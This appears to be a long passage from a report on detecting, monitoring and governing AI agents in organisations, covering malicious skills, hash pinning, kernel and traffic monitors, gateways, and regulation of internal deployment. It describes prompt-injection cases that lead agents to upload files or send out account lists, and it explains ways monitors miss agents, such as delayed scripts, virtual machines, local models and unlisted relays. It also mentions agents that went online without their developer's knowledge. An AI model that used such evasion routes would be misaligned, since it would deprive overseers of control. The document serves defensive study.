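VirusTotal did well on skills from public sites because 609 of the 703 delivered ordinary malware, which antivirus products already recognise. Two accounts had published 81% of them, and after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, only 193 remained. A high score on these skills is little evidence that VirusTotal can detect attacks that consist only of written instructions.

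Running a skill is also a less conclusive test for such attacks. Malicious code opens files or network connections that a monitor can record, but an agent that follows a bad instruction may only write a misleading answer. Guo and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge the agent's replies and accepted a skill even if the agent noticed the attack and refused to cooperate.

Other studies show that scanners often disagree. Koc, Rivera and Erichsen (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three types of scanner on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from only one scanner. *After the Party* (2026) estimates that the scanners it studied detected about 22% to 61% of the skills they should have flagged. Yang and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner detected 36.1% of malicious skills with fixed rules alone, and between 88.1% and 95.1% with a language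 model.

### Detecting a change without understanding it

A company can detect that an agent has changed without evaluating the change. Cohen proved that no program can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent, but any computer can check whether two files contain the same bytes.

The usual tool is a hash, the same kind of file fingerprint Unit 42 used to search for known samples. A company records the hash of each file it approves and checks that the hash still matches before an agent loads the file.

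An attacker can avoid a match on a scanner's list of known malicious files by changing one byte, which gave virus writers an advantage for years. The same change gets a file blocked on a machine that runs only files on an approved list, so a script that rewrote itself every hour would be blocked after its first rewrite.

One of the malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' study was a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three extra lines, which told the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded the user's files. The instructions were 98.3% identical to the original, so a human reviewer could easily miss the difference. If someone tried to replace the approved version with this copy, a hash check would detect the change immediately.

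The approved fingerprints and the checking program have to be stored where the agent can't write, or the agent could change a file and its fingerprint together. A nightly check would still miss a file that changes at noon and changes back at six.

With signed builds, a company doesn't have to send every machine a new list for each release. Its build system digitally signs approved software, and machines run only software with a valid signature. A signature proves where the software came from, not that it is harmless, as the signed malware Recipe Lister showed. Signing also offers little protection if an agent can submit its own code to a build system that signs everything automatically.

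Read-only deployment goes further by putting the agent's code, prompts and skills on storage that the agent can't modify. It can't prevent monkey patching, which happens in working memory, but restarting the program from the original files removes those changes. An agent that keeps notes between sessions still needs writable storage, and those notes can influence what it does next.

*ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool servers, says that the programs connecting to these servers typically don't check a tool again after its first approval. A company can add this check by pinning the tool definitions. When someone approves a tool, the connecting program stores a fingerprint of its name, description and input format, then blocks the tool if any of them changes. Pinning would detect a new instruction in a tool's description, but it would miss a server operator changing the code behind an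 identical description, which *MCP-38* gives as another example of a rug pull.

A company can also set an alarm for when an agent runs code it has just written. The alarm needs to cover new scripts, new machine code, and text that a program runs directly without saving it to a file. Any such event is suspicious for an agent that books meeting rooms, but a coding agent may cause hundreds a day as part of its normal work.

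### A changed skill and a changed model

Suppose the room-booking agent consists of a code file, a skill file and a settings file that names its model as `assistant-latest`. On Monday the company approves all three and records their fingerprints. On Tuesday the agent adds a line to its skill file: "Choose the largest free room." On Wednesday, after the company has restored the file, the provider replaces the model behind `assistant-latest`.

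| Day | Code file | Skill file | Settings file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Matches | Matches | Matches | No alarm |
| Tuesday | Matches | Changed | Matches | Alarm |
| Wednesday | Matches | Matches | Matches | No alarm |

Tuesday's check detects the new line but can't determine whether it is helpful, careless or malicious. On Wednesday every file is identical to the approved version, so the check passes. The agent may still start behaving differently, for instance by booking a second room as a backup.

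Hashing more of the company's files wouldn't help, because the model changes on the provider's machines. If the provider offers a name for one fixed version, the company can use that instead of `assistant-latest`, but it has to trust the provider not to change the model behind that name. A company that runs the model on its own machines can hash the weights file and check it like any other file.

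The company could also send the model the same 100 test requests every day, but models can give different answers to the same request. If the old model handles 95% of such requests correctly, and its mistakes are independent, chance will produce daily scores between about 91 and 99. A new model that scored 93 would not stand out, even if it made a serious new mistake on requests the test didn't include.

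### Agents that are supposed to change

One objection is that useful agents routinely change. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores by rewriting itself, and an assistant that remembers a customer's preferences has to save them. Staff will soon ignore alarms if every saved preference triggers one.

A company can deal with this by treating each change as a new version. The agent proposes a change, the system saves it alongside the old version, and the change takes effect only after approval. Zhang and colleagues' archive keeps many earlier versions, so researchers can trace how an agent developed. Even without an approval step, saved versions let the company find out when a problem began and restore an earlier version.

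Approval takes time, though. If a company's agents make 1,000 changes a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the reviews take almost 17 hours. An automated check could reduce that time. The best detector in Yang and colleagues' tests found 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones, at an estimated cost of about a tenth of a cent per skill.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 daily changes are harmful and the detector has the same error rates on small edits as on whole skills. It would flag about nine harmful changes and 62 harmless ones a day, so reviewers would read 71 changes instead of 1,000. It would miss about five harmful changes a week.

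The company could let agents save simple notes without review but require a person to approve new code, tools or permissions. Reviewers would then spend their time on the changes where a mistake could do the most damage. Such changes deserve attention even if nobody means harm. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a skill with harmless content can still be risky if it gives an agent too much authority. Notes still need limits, since a note can contain an instruction that the agent later follows.

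Freezing versions also delays security fixes. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recommends pinning the versions of an agent's software libraries so that a malicious update can't install itself automatically. But an old version may have a security flaw. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes such a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used program for connecting to tool servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. A company that had pinned the flawed version would have remained exposed until someone approved the update.

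## What runtime monitoring has to watch

Fingerprints and pinned versions can show whether an agent has changed, but not what it did with its tools. To learn that, a company has to monitor the agent while it runs. An agent needs a machine to run on, replies from a model, and files or accounts to act on, so it can leave traces in the operating system, network traffic, account records, bills and a chip's power use. Some of these traces only suggest that a program uses a model, while others show what the program did with the model's replies.

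### Processes, files and system calls

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record these actions whatever language or framework the agent uses.

On Linux, such monitors often rely on eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets an administrator load a small program into the running kernel. The kernel runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as another program opening a file. Before running the program, the kernel checks that it will finish and can't corrupt memory. This doesn't contradict Turing's proof, because the kernel can reject any program it can't verify. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that eBPF requires no changes to the agent, and that a compromised agent would find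 it harder to tamper with a monitor inside the kernel.

System calls alone don't show why an agent acted. They may show that a program wrote to a file, but not whether a user had asked for that. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore links an agent's system calls to its conversation with the model. The conversation is encrypted in transit, but the agent's own machine has to handle the readable text. AgentSight uses eBPF to watch the encryption and decryption functions in common libraries such as OpenSSL, and copies each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption.

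AgentSight also records which programs the agent starts, which files it opens and where it connects. To link an action to a model's reply, it checks whether the action came from the agent or a program the agent started, and whether it happened within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply. It also checks whether the action contains file names, web addresses or commands from the reply. A second language model then checks the combined record for anything suspicious.

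Zheng and colleagues describe three case studies. In one, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In another, AgentSight caught a research agent repeating a failed web search with the same wrong inputs. In the third, it monitored six coding agents working together, some of which were held up by files that others had locked.

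These cases illustrate the method but don't provide an error rate. The evidence on how much AgentSight slows an agent down is better, because *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it again alongside its own monitor. Both teams used Claude Code, but on different machines and with somewhat different tasks.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
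| Understanding a repository | 3.4% slower | 4.5% slower | 4.5% slower |
| Writing code | 4.9% slower | 2.5% slower | 8.0% slower |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% slower | 1.7% slower | 7.7% slower |

Zheng and colleagues claim an overhead below 3%, which is true of their average (2.9%) but not of every task. All these figures are rough, because each is based on only three or five runs and an agent may take a different number of steps each time. For example, compiling was 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe partly switched off than with no monitor.

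AgentLoupe closes a gap in AgentSight, which follows only an agent and the programs descended from it. If the agent writes a script and sets the operating system's scheduler to run it an hour later, the scheduler starts the script, so AgentSight can't connect the script to the agent. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model. When the agent writes a file, the file receives the label, and so does any program that later opens or runs the file. In a test with a delayed attack of this kind, Bao and colleagues traced the attack back to the exchange that caused it.

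In a second test, one session of a coding agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file, and a later session read and followed it. The label on the file again linked the two sessions. But labels can spread to programs that have little to do with the agent, or fail to reach programs that should have them. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often either happens.

AgentSight starts from a known agent, so it is little help in finding a hidden one. AgentLoupe recognises model messages by keywords, and a company that applied this check to every program might also find unregistered agents. The check would probably miss messages in an unfamiliar format. It would probably also miss programs with their own encryption code, unless someone attached a probe to that code too.

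*Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes another eBPF monitor, assumes that the kernel is trustworthy and that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. A monitor is also limited to the system it runs on. When Canale and Soulis ran an agent in a Linux virtual machine on their Windows computer, none of their detectors on the Windows side found it.

How many traces an agent leaves depends on how it was built and installed. Canale and Soulis looked for six kinds of evidence, including installed files, settings and past activity. Claude Code left all six. A short home-made Python agent left only two, a command shell and a connection to Anthropic's servers.

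### Where the traffic goes

If a program connects to `api.anthropic.com`, it probably uses a model. A monitor on the company's network can check for such connections without software installed on each machine. But it can't identify which program made the connection, and it misses laptops that people use on other networks. Encrypted Client Hello, an internet standard published in March 2026, also hides the server's name in the opening message of a connection, although DNS lookups and IP addresses may still reveal it.

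A monitor on the machine can identify the program making a connection, but it may have only a numerical address for the server the program connects to. Anthropic publishes the addresses reserved for its service, so a match is strong evidence that the program is contacting Anthropic. Many other providers share addresses with unrelated websites, so for those Canale and Soulis had to use the computer's temporary record of the domain names it had recently looked up.

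In one test, agents kept a connection open for six minutes to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq. Each agent ran three times, and all 12 connections lasted the full six minutes. After 295 seconds, the detector could no longer match any of them to a provider. It recognised the OpenAI connection for 55 seconds in one run, for 10 seconds in another, and never in the third. A monitor that continuously records name lookups would avoid this problem, but it would have to collect and store much more data.

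The detector also has to have a name on its list to recognise it. Its list had 184 entries, and it missed an agent that used a relay not on the list. If 40 applications send their requests through a company wrapper, the outgoing traffic shows only that one internal service contacting a provider, so the company needs the service's own logs to find out which application made each request.

A local model makes no outside calls. Canale and Soulis's detector still found an agent that used a simulated local model, because the model's server used the standard port (a numbered connection point on a machine) for Ollama. The detector can also recognise common software libraries for running models, but it could miss a local model that used neither that port nor those libraries.

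### The shape of encrypted traffic

Encryption hides what a message contains, but not when it arrives or roughly how long it is. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services send them one at a time or in small groups as the model produces them. TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, adds a roughly constant amount to each message:

encrypted size = original size + constant

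A longer token therefore produces a larger message, and an observer can record the sequence of message sizes and pauses across a whole reply without decrypting anything.

*Whisper Leak*, by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether such sequences reveal the topic of a conversation. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and asked each version 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted replies of 28 models, and trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering conversations.

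A classifier would score 100% if it ranked every money laundering conversation above all the others. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. (The paper's text says above 98%, but its results table shows only 13 models at that level.) Conversations with Amazon's Nova Lite were the hardest to classify, with a score of 71.2%.

McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case in which only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of these conversations without any false alarms. Microsoft cautions in *Whisper Leak* (2025), its blog post about the research, that these figures are projections from limited test data.

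The statistical rule used for the million Mutation Engine samples applies here too. Even if a classifier had made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.026%, or two to three false alarms in every 10,000 conversations. At that rate, if the classifier caught a fifth of the money laundering conversations, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

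The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI now adds random text of varying length to streamed replies, and Microsoft and Mistral added similar padding. In a test with GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, padding reduced a classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft considers the remaining risk too small to matter in practice.

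Whisper Leak is good evidence that model traffic has a recognisable pattern. But all the recorded traffic came from models, so the study can't show how well a monitor would distinguish model traffic from a company's emails, backups and video calls.

Later work has a similar limitation. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with 10 models and identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. They also recorded teams of agents at work and identified which of 10 kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. But their classifiers always had to choose one of the 10 options, so traffic that came from none of the models, such as a video call, would still have been assigned to one of them.

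To use traffic shape, a company needs equipment that records traffic on the network path and classifiers that it retrains as services change. Padding that protects users from eavesdroppers also makes the traffic harder for the company to classify. A match does not prove that a program uses AI, because malware can disguise its traffic, as Akamai found.

### Accounts, bills and chips

Model providers' records can show which account used a model, when and how much. If every application has its own key, the company can quickly trace an unexpected request to the application that made it, but if 40 applications share a key, the records show only that one of the 40 made it. Issuing and replacing separate keys takes some administrative work, but the company can then trace requests without reading any messages.

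Personal accounts don't appear in the company's records. Nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts, according to *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), a report from the security vendor Akamai. That figure covers conversations rather than agents, but an employee can also run an agent with a personal key.

An agent needs account credentials to act, for example to read a mailbox or approve a payment. The activity logs for those accounts can be the best evidence of what it did. But if the agent uses an employee's account, the mail server's log may not distinguish its actions from the employee's. Giving each agent its own account solves this, and lets the company cut off the agent without locking out a person.

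Monitoring bills is an easy way to detect heavy use, but it can miss light use. At $3 per million tokens, an agent that makes 200 requests a day of 3,000 tokens each costs $1.80 a day, or about $54 a month, which would be easy to miss on a monthly bill of $50,000. If the same agent got stuck in a loop and made 200 requests a minute, it would cost about $2,600 a day. A spending alert would catch the loop, but it wouldn't show what the agent was trying to do.

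A local model doesn't appear on a provider's bill either, but it needs hardware. Large models usually run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do many calculations at once. If an accelerator is busy on a server that is only supposed to store invoices, the company has reason to investigate.

A chip's own software can report how busy the chip is, but Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator can fake or replay those reports. They instead measured the power draw of an Nvidia H200 from outside the chip, recording 930 five-second traces that covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier could use these traces to distinguish training a model, running a trained model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

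Their probe took 10 million readings a second, or 50 million per trace. A slower and cheaper sensor might be enough, since most of the signal from AI work was below about 20 kilohertz. But these measurements came from a single chip, and they identify only the broad type of work, so a translation feature and an agent that pays invoices both count as running a trained model. A small model on an ordinary processor might not use an accelerator.

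### A gateway for model requests

A model gateway is a service that all of a company's applications must use for model requests, which it passes on to a provider or a local model. Because applications send their requests directly to the gateway, it can record the readable text, the application's identity, the chosen model and the reply.

These records are often enough to identify an agent, because they show the loop of tool choices and results, which a simple translation feature doesn't produce. Some home-made agents describe their tools in the ordinary text of the prompt, so a reviewer may have to read a few exchanges to recognise the loop.

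The gateway's record of an exchange ends when it delivers the reply. If the model asks to approve a payment, the gateway can't show whether the application approved it. A kernel monitor can record part of what happens next. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, rates kernel monitoring as the hardest kind to bypass, but warns that it can't judge whether an action matches what the user wanted. It recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop for a gateway or another control that has this context.

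Developers have to adapt their applications to a gateway, which slows every request slightly and can stop every AI feature in the company at once if it fails. It may also collect a large store of confidential prompts, which the company then has to protect.

### Detecting and permitting

A gateway records only the requests that reach it, so the company also has to block other routes to the models. One option is a firewall that blocks known model providers for every machine except the gateway. If an unregistered agent calls OpenAI directly, the request fails and the firewall can log the attempt. But an agent that uses a relay missing from the firewall's blocklist would still get through.

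A stricter firewall uses default deny, blocking every outgoing connection unless someone has approved the destination. It would also block the unlisted relay, even if nobody knew the relay had anything to do with AI. Like a machine that runs only approved files, this firewall only checks a list. A company can apply the same rule to accelerators by letting only registered jobs use them.

Permission to use a model usually covers a whole service. If a company allows its invoicing service to use a model to translate letters, someone could add an agent to that service, and the agent's requests would also have valid permission. The company would need to check the gateway's records to notice that the requests now included payment tools.

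The company can also restrict what an agent does after receiving a reply. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that uses eBPF to enforce rules about an agent's actions and gives the agent the reason when it blocks one. On 361 safety tasks, the system prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, and it slowed the work by 1.9% to 8.4%.

Default deny works only if the company controls every route between its programs and a model. This is realistic for servers in its own data centre, but much less so for a laptop connected through someone's phone, a contractor's computer or a supplier's service that itself uses a model. Akamai advises companies to work out which AI addresses should be in use and restrict unnecessary access to others, but they can do this only on networks they manage. An administrator who can edit the firewall's rules can also add an exception and perhaps delete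 the record of it.

Canale and Soulis argue that blocking an AI tool at work may also lead employees to use it on personal devices, where the company can't see it. Their detector therefore shows employees a notice about company policy and records that they accepted it, but never blocks anything. Their argument against blocking is good for laptops, where most unapproved use is well-intentioned, but weaker for a payment server, which should need only a short list of connections that rarely changes.

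### One hidden agent in the records

Suppose an employee adds an agent to a company's invoicing service to read suppliers' emails and decide which invoices to pay. The agent gets its prompt and the model's address from a settings server, and the employee pays for the model through a personal account. A scan of the service's code finds nothing. The server running the service has a kernel monitor that can copy messages before encryption, but the firewall allows all outgoing connections.

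| Record | Monday's entries | What they establish |
|---|---|---|
| Network destinations | 140 connections to a model provider | Some program on the server probably uses a model |
| Traffic shape | Replies arrive in many small pieces | This is consistent with a model's streamed text |
| System calls | The invoicing program made the connections, and contacted the payment system after 30 of the replies | Which program is responsible, and that it may be acting on the replies |
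| Messages before encryption | The prompt offers the tools `read_email` and `approve_payment`, and the replies choose between them | The model is choosing actions |
| Payment records | The invoicing account approved 30 payments | What the agent did, if the payments match the replies |
| Company bill, accelerators and gateway | Nothing unusual | The model is probably running elsewhere, on another account |

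The messages and the matching system calls together are the best evidence that an agent exists, because they show the program carrying out the model's choices. Without the messages, the company would have only a strong suspicion, because a program that uses a model to translate emails and then pays invoices by fixed rules could produce the same connections and payments. Blocking the provider for an hour would show whether the payments depend on the model, but payments made by fixed rules could also stop if they need the translations.

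To show what the agent did, the company has to match individual replies with individual payments. For example, a reply at 10:14:03 might ask to approve invoice 5521, and the payment system might record that payment 0.2 seconds later. Thirty such matches with the right invoice numbers would leave little doubt about what the agent did. They would not show how it would respond to a fraudulent invoice unless it had received one.

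If the employee moved the model onto the invoicing server, the connections to the provider would disappear and an accelerator might become busy. The program might send its prompts to the local model unencrypted. AgentSight's probes on the encryption functions would then record nothing, and the monitor would need to capture the local traffic directly. The payment records would look the same.

With default deny, the agent's first request would fail, and the company would learn, before the agent paid anyone, that the invoicing program had tried to reach a model provider. But the company would have no replies or payments to infer the agent's purpose from, so it would have to ask the employee or read the prompt on the settings server.

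### What monitoring reveals about people

The messages are the most useful evidence in this example and the most intrusive to collect. A monitor that copies prompts before encryption also copies whatever employees and customers have written in them, which may include passwords or medical details. In AgentSight, a second model reviews the records. If an outside company runs such a model, that company receives the same information.

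Traffic can reveal a lot about a person even when its text is encrypted. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used encrypted traffic to identify which of 50 agents someone was using. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.866. They then used the identified agents to infer the occupations of 49 real users, and the correct occupational group was among their top three guesses 69.1% of the time. Random guessing among the 12 groups would achieve 25%.

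Canale and Soulis designed their detector to collect as little data as possible. It never records prompts or file contents, and it records the name of a setting that holds an API key but not the key itself. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds, so hourly scans barely affect the computer. But they acknowledge that the hourly results form a timeline of when each employee works with an agent.

Canale and Soulis also note that, under EU data protection rules, an employer needs a legal basis for such monitoring and must limit the data to what is necessary. Consent is rarely a suitable basis, because employees may not feel free to refuse. They advise employers to assume that hourly scans of every laptop require a formal impact assessment. French law requires employers to tell employees about monitoring in advance, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. By contrast,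 Microsoft says in the guidance for its own scans for local agents that "end users are not notified or affected".

A company can reduce the intrusion by starting with destinations, keys and tool names, and reading messages only when it finds a reason to in those records. It would miss some agents that are detectable only from their messages. The invoicing service's connections to a model provider would be reason enough, and the company might need to read only one day of one program's messages.

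## Agents that a company runs inside its own systems

Installing kernel monitors, firewalls or gateways requires the cooperation of whoever runs the machines. A company can install them to find an agent in its own invoicing service, but an auditor or regulator has to ask. Internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built or operates it, is therefore the hardest case for outsiders. Anyone can buy a product and test it, but an agent that only employees use may leave no trace outside the company, which owns the code, network and logs that would reveal it.

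AI developers are harder still to check from outside, because they can use their own models. An engineer at such a company might write:

```
from lab_tools import ask
reply = ask(task, model="candidate-7")
```

This code uses no public library, API key or known web address, and a scanner would not recognize the model's name. It resembles the call to the internal room-booking service, but here the company both provides and uses the model, so nobody else has a record of the requests. When a company rents a model, the provider has a record too.

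Developers often use new models internally for AI research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A list of released products would leave those models out.

A company may look for internal agents that its staff did not declare, or an outsider may check what the company itself declares. The company can search any machine it owns, while the outsider depends on records from the company.

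### Agents that staff did not declare

The best independent evidence on undeclared AI at work comes from surveys of employees. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than half of the employees who used AI at work said they had hidden it. This is consistent with Akamai's finding that many workplace AI conversations use personal accounts. But the survey covered every kind of AI tool, and an employee who secretly uses a chatbot to improve an email isn't running an agent. Neither finding shows how many employees run agents.

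A company could ask its own staff, but people who have hidden an agent may not admit it. Survey researchers deal with this problem by a method called randomised response. Each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly whether they run an undeclared agent. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, so honesty carries little risk. If *y* is the share of "yes" answers, the share of employees with an undeclared agent is about

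2*y* − 1

In a company of 1,000 people, 540 "yes" answers would suggest that 8% of employees, or about 80 people, run an undeclared agent. Because of the uncertainty added by the coin tosses, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 140. The company would learn roughly how many employees run undeclared agents, but not where any of the agents are.

Two technical searches can provide another estimate. Suppose a code scan finds 60 undeclared agents and a search of network records finds 50, and 30 agents appear in both results. The network search found half of the agents that the scan found. If it also found half of all the agents, there are about 100:

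60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two searches found 80 different agents in total, so about 20 remain undetected. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch and checking how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that an agent missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. This is probably wrong for AI agents, because both searches could easily miss one that uses a private wrapper and a local model. If the assumption is wrong, the real number is above 100, and the agents missing from the estimate are the hardest to find. The company should therefore treat the result as a minimum.

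Even an AI developer may not know where all its agents are. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that independent researchers found agents, apparently OpenAI's, that had used an obscure German wiki for over a month without the company's knowledge. OpenAI would not confirm that the agents were its own. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more such sites in the following days. The volunteers could find these agents only because the agents had posted on public websites, so they could not have found an agent that stayed on the company's network.

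### What the rules require on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was an early attempt to make AI developers account for how they use their models internally. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from using their own models internally, such as a model getting around human oversight.

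The companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

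The law defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could therefore run thousands of agents that write code, read email or pay invoices and never have to list them. The company also writes the summaries itself, and the law gives the state no routine right to inspect the systems behind them. California's attorney general can sue over violations and could seek evidence in a lawsuit, but first needs a reason to suspect a violation.

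Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on what developers report. The version agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets more requirements for the companies that sign it. Those with the most powerful models agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, report to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators, who need adequate access to the model. But the code doesn't entitle evaluators to search a company's repositories or the logs of its internal agents to find out where it uses the model.

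Under the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code of practice, the European Commission may request access to a general-purpose model through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", to check compliance or investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and its powers to enforce these duties began in August 2026. Of these measures, the Act provides the clearest legal route to a developer's code, but the access concerns the model and may not cover every internal program that uses it.

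The Act is also unclear about how far it covers a model that a company never sells. Its duties mostly begin when a company places a model on the EU market. The introductory text exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer and a regulator could read those two statements differently.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. These controls are meant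 to address a central risk of internal agents by ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A lab could meet the commitment by hiring an auditor by the deadline, even if the auditor then spent a year negotiating over what to inspect.

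| Measure | What it adds on internal use | Access to code, logs or running systems |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, regular risk summaries, incident reports | No routine access |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster incident reports, from January 2027 | No routine access |
| EU code of practice | Risk assessments and, in many cases, outside evaluation | Access to the model for evaluators |
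| EU AI Act | Power to investigate general-purpose models | The Commission may request access to the model, including source code |
| White House Accord | Internal team, external auditor and internal controls | No right of access among the published commitments |

None of these measures gives an outsider a standing right to search a company's systems for undeclared agents.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

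Some developers have let outsiders see more than the law requires. Under one such arrangement, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, produced *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This involves internal deployment because some of the models doing the work aren't available to the public.

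METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used for training in each area, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

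METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this date puts a model the company never released on the same timeline as its public ones. Outsiders rarely have this information, and without it they may assume that a model was first used when it launched.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it. It based this partly on a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI and acknowledged that this estimate was uncertain.

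Readers can examine the argument from benchmarks, but not most of the evidence that METR found more informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the material it removed included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, so readers know where evidence is missing, which they would not learn from an ordinary company report.

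The access had other limits. METR worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped a planned check partway through, which would have covered how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it receives access and free model use from several of the companies it evaluates.

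METR's task was to measure a rate of progress, so its report is not evidence that Anthropic's list of internal agents is complete. The report does show that an outsider with access to internal records can find problems that are hidden in the public version of a document.

### What METR found by comparing versions

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that it included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

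The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would probably have drawn a different conclusion from "roughly two", and the difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

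An earlier review by METR (2026) found a smaller mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey about an internal model. The miscount mattered more because the sample was small, which METR had also criticised. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate, but it accepted the conclusion that risk was very low, because other evidence supported that conclusion. Someone who had only the published summary could not have noticed the miscount.

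Such comparisons depend on the company sharing the fuller version. Anthropic gave the evaluators both redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator with both drafts can check whether the redactions make the public version misleading. But if a company left an agent out of both drafts, comparing them would not reveal the omission.

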